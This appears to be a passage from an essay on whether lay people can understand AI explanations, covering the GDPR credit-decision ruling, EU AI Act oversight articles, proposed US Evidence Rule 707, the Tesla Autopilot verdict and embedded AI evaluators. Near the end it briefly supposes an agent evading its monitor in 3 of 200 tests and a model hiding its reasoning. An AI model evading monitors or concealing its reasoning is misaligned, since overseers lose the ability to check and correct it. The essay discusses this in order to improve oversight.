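| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The person overseeing the system | Recognize its limits and override it |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Someone affected by a decision based on the system's output | Learn the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

None of these provisions requires anyone to test whether the recipient has understood.

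The GDPR has entitled people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions since 2018, and the EU's highest court has clarified what that means. The case began when an Austrian phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract. The company relied on an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, although CK's credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

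The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 that CK was entitled to an explanation that made it possible to understand and challenge the decision (court summary, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). Handing over an algorithm would not be enough, because few customers could understand it. The court suggested that a company could instead tell customers how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. This is a counterfactual explanation, which lay readers often mistake for a list of the most important factors. A company could therefore follow the court's suggestion and still mislead a customer about why the application failed.

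If a customer complains, a regulator or a judge reads the text of the explanation and decides whether it was clear enough, but they probably read such texts more easily than the customer does. EU law is stricter about medicines, where a 2001 directive requires package leaflets to reflect consultations with patients about whether the leaflets are clear and easy to use. A lender could likewise show a draft explanation to 20 customers and ask each what they would have to change to be approved for the loan.

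The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include those used in recruitment, credit scoring and policing. Under Article 13, the maker's instructions must be "relevant, accessible and comprehensible" to the organization that uses the system. Article 14 requires that the person overseeing the system be able to interpret its output correctly and stay aware of the risk of relying on it too much. The organization must choose an overseer with suitable training, but neither it nor the maker has to check whether that person can tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

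All three articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU legislators have since agreed to postpone Articles 13 and 14 until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. They did not postpone Article 86, but it only covers high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk have been postponed. A company might therefore argue that nobody can use the right yet.

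Article 86 fits the UK jurors' preferences fairly well. It covers recruitment and much of policing, where most jurors thought explanations were important, but not most diagnostic software, which the Act regulates as a medical device. Van der Veer and colleagues argue for this kind of distinction, because a right to an explanation in every case could reduce accuracy for patients, who value it more than an explanation.

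### Proposed Rule 707

US evidence law has a different gap. An expert witness who relies on an AI system must show that it is reliable, but a non-expert witness may not have to. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. No rule squarely forbids this, according to the abstract of Bellin's article in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026).

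A committee that advises the federal courts drafted a new Rule 707 to close the gap. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out the latest draft. If AI output would count as expert testimony if it came from a person, whoever offers it must show that it will help the jury, that it rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, and that the system applied those methods reliably to the case. This would ordinarily require an expert who can explain how the system produced the evidence. In exceptional cases, other proof of reliability could be enough, such as convincing tests with a low error rate.

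When nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the committee would have judges exclude most evidence from it, unless an expert can describe how developers trained the system and show that it rarely errs. The UK jurors similarly accepted a good record in place of an explanation in the hospital settings.

The draft has an important weakness as a way to inform jurors, because the expert's explanation is for the judge, who decides before the trial whether to admit the evidence. A party could then present the AI output to the jury without calling the expert. The committee recognizes that jurors would see no cross-examination, and suggests that judges consider warning them that machine-generated evidence can be wrong and is not reliable just because a machine produced it.

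Such a warning leaves out how often the machine is wrong, so a juror may dismiss the evidence or treat the warning as a formality. If facial recognition software compared a robber's face with a million photographs and wrongly matched one in 100,000, telling the jury to expect about ten false matches would be more useful.

The draft also includes no check that jurors have understood. Its requirement that the evidence "will help the trier of fact" comes closest, but the judge alone would decide whether the evidence meets it, and many judges themselves struggle to understand error rates.

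The rule is unlikely to take effect soon. Proskauer's *Machine generated evidence challenges the federal rules* reports that the public could comment from August 2025 to February 2026, and that the advisory committee decided in May not to advance the rule. The committee above the advisory committee agreed in June. Most commentators had objected that the original term, "machine-generated" evidence, was too broad. A few thought there was no problem to solve yet, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

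The advisory committee planned a symposium with technical experts for October 2026. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for over three years, and Law360 has since reported that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. Bellin proposes instead to use the rule against hearsay, which keeps out many secondhand statements. The committee doubts that hearsay law applies, because the usual remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the speaker, which is impossible with a program.

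### Jurors who had to judge an AI system

The best-known recent trial of this kind concerned Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. In 2019 a Tesla in Florida ran through a junction and killed a young woman standing beside a parked car. The driver had dropped his phone and had his foot on the accelerator while he looked for it. Tesla's lawyers told the jury that pressing the accelerator overrode Autopilot's speed control and that the driver alone was to blame. Lawyers for the victims argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let drivers use it on roads it wasn't designed for.

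In 2025 the jury found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the harm at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 the judge refused to overturn the $243 million award, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026).

The split suggests that the jurors did not simply accept either side's account, but it doesn't show what they understood about the system. They may have worked out what Autopilot still controlled once the driver pressed the accelerator, or they may have compromised because they were unsure. A researcher could have learned more by asking each juror, after the verdict, whether the car would have braked if the driver had taken his foot off the pedal.

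Much of the case did not depend on such details. The jurors also had to decide what an ordinary driver would expect from something called "Autopilot". They were as well placed as any engineer to answer that, since the driver was a lay person who had to rely on Tesla's account of its own system. A jury that hears the states' claims against OpenAI might be in a similar position when it considers what parents understood "safe" to mean.

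Other cases settled before a jury could decide them. In September 2026 Tesla settled with the family of a man who died when his car, with Autopilot on, hit a parked fire truck (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*). It had already settled a case over a fatal crash involving its more advanced Full Self-Driving system (Claims Journal, 2026, *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving*). The chatbot company Character.AI has also settled claims that its product harmed users (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). Companies may be most eager to settle when they expect a jury to side against them, so the cases that reach a verdict are probably not typical.

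A Texas trial in September 2026 raised the simpler question of whether an expert had relied on AI. Lawyers for victims of a factory explosion, who were suing the manufacturer 3M, claimed that ChatGPT had written more than 80% of a defense expert's report. One of the expert's prompts was "Show how 3M is 0% at fault for the explosion at Watson Grinding", according to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*.

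That prompt may be the easiest explanation to understand in any of these cases. Nobody needs to know how a language model works to see that the expert had asked for a particular conclusion. The prompt also suggests a test that a lay person could follow, which is to ask ChatGPT to show that 3M was entirely at fault and see whether it argues that equally well. If it does, the report is weak evidence for either side. But the prompt explains only why the report favored 3M. The report's arguments could still be right, and an engineer would have to check them.

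### Evaluators inside the companies

Lay people would have less to understand if somebody they trusted did the checking for them. The judge Learned Hand suggested that an expert whom neither side had hired should advise the jury. The EU's court gave judges and regulators a similar role in CK's case. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025) explains that a company that considers part of an explanation a trade secret must show that part to a court or a data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

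AI companies have begun to let outsiders do some of this work. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six members of METR's staff had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

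Evaluators with this access can ask which version of a model produced a result, look at the tests the model failed, or remove a hint from a prompt to see whether the answer changes. Readers of a report can't make these checks, which are especially valuable when an explanation may be unfaithful. A director could then ask whether METR agrees with the company's safety claim without learning what a feature or a time horizon is.

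The director still has to decide whether to trust METR. This is partly a more familiar problem, because it concerns who pays the evaluators, who can end their access and how often they have been right. However, lay people may not think to ask about these things. The Arizona jurors, for example, seldom questioned experts about their credentials. That is sensible when jurors can examine the substance themselves, but a board that relies on an evaluator has chosen not to examine it.

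Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. But bank examiners represent a government agency with legal powers, and a bank can't ask them to leave, whereas METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it. Evaluators who want to keep such access have an incentive to avoid giving offense. They also have an incentive to be candid, because their value depends mostly on a reputation for independence. It is too early to tell which incentive will matter more.

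The companies' remaining control over publication can also mislead readers even when every sentence in a report is true. Suppose an evaluator finds that an agent got past its monitor in 3 of 200 tests, and the company removes the description of how it did so because it would help attackers. Even if the redaction is justified, directors would have to guess how difficult the method was, much as jurors guessed about insurance. Delaying the report until after the board's vote or the model's release could have a larger effect than redacting it.

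Limiting an evaluation to an agreed scope creates a similar risk. An evaluator who examined only whether a model hides its reasoning could truthfully report no serious problems, and a reader could take this as approval of the whole model. Hiring a second evaluator helps if the two examine different questions. If they examine the same question and disagree, lay readers may become more skeptical of both, as mock jurors did with opposing experts.

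Evaluators could easily fix some of this by beginning each report with the questions they did not examine and stating whether anything the company removed would change their conclusions. A director needs no technical knowledge to understand either statement. A board could refuse to vote until it has both, although one appointed by the company may be reluctant to insist.
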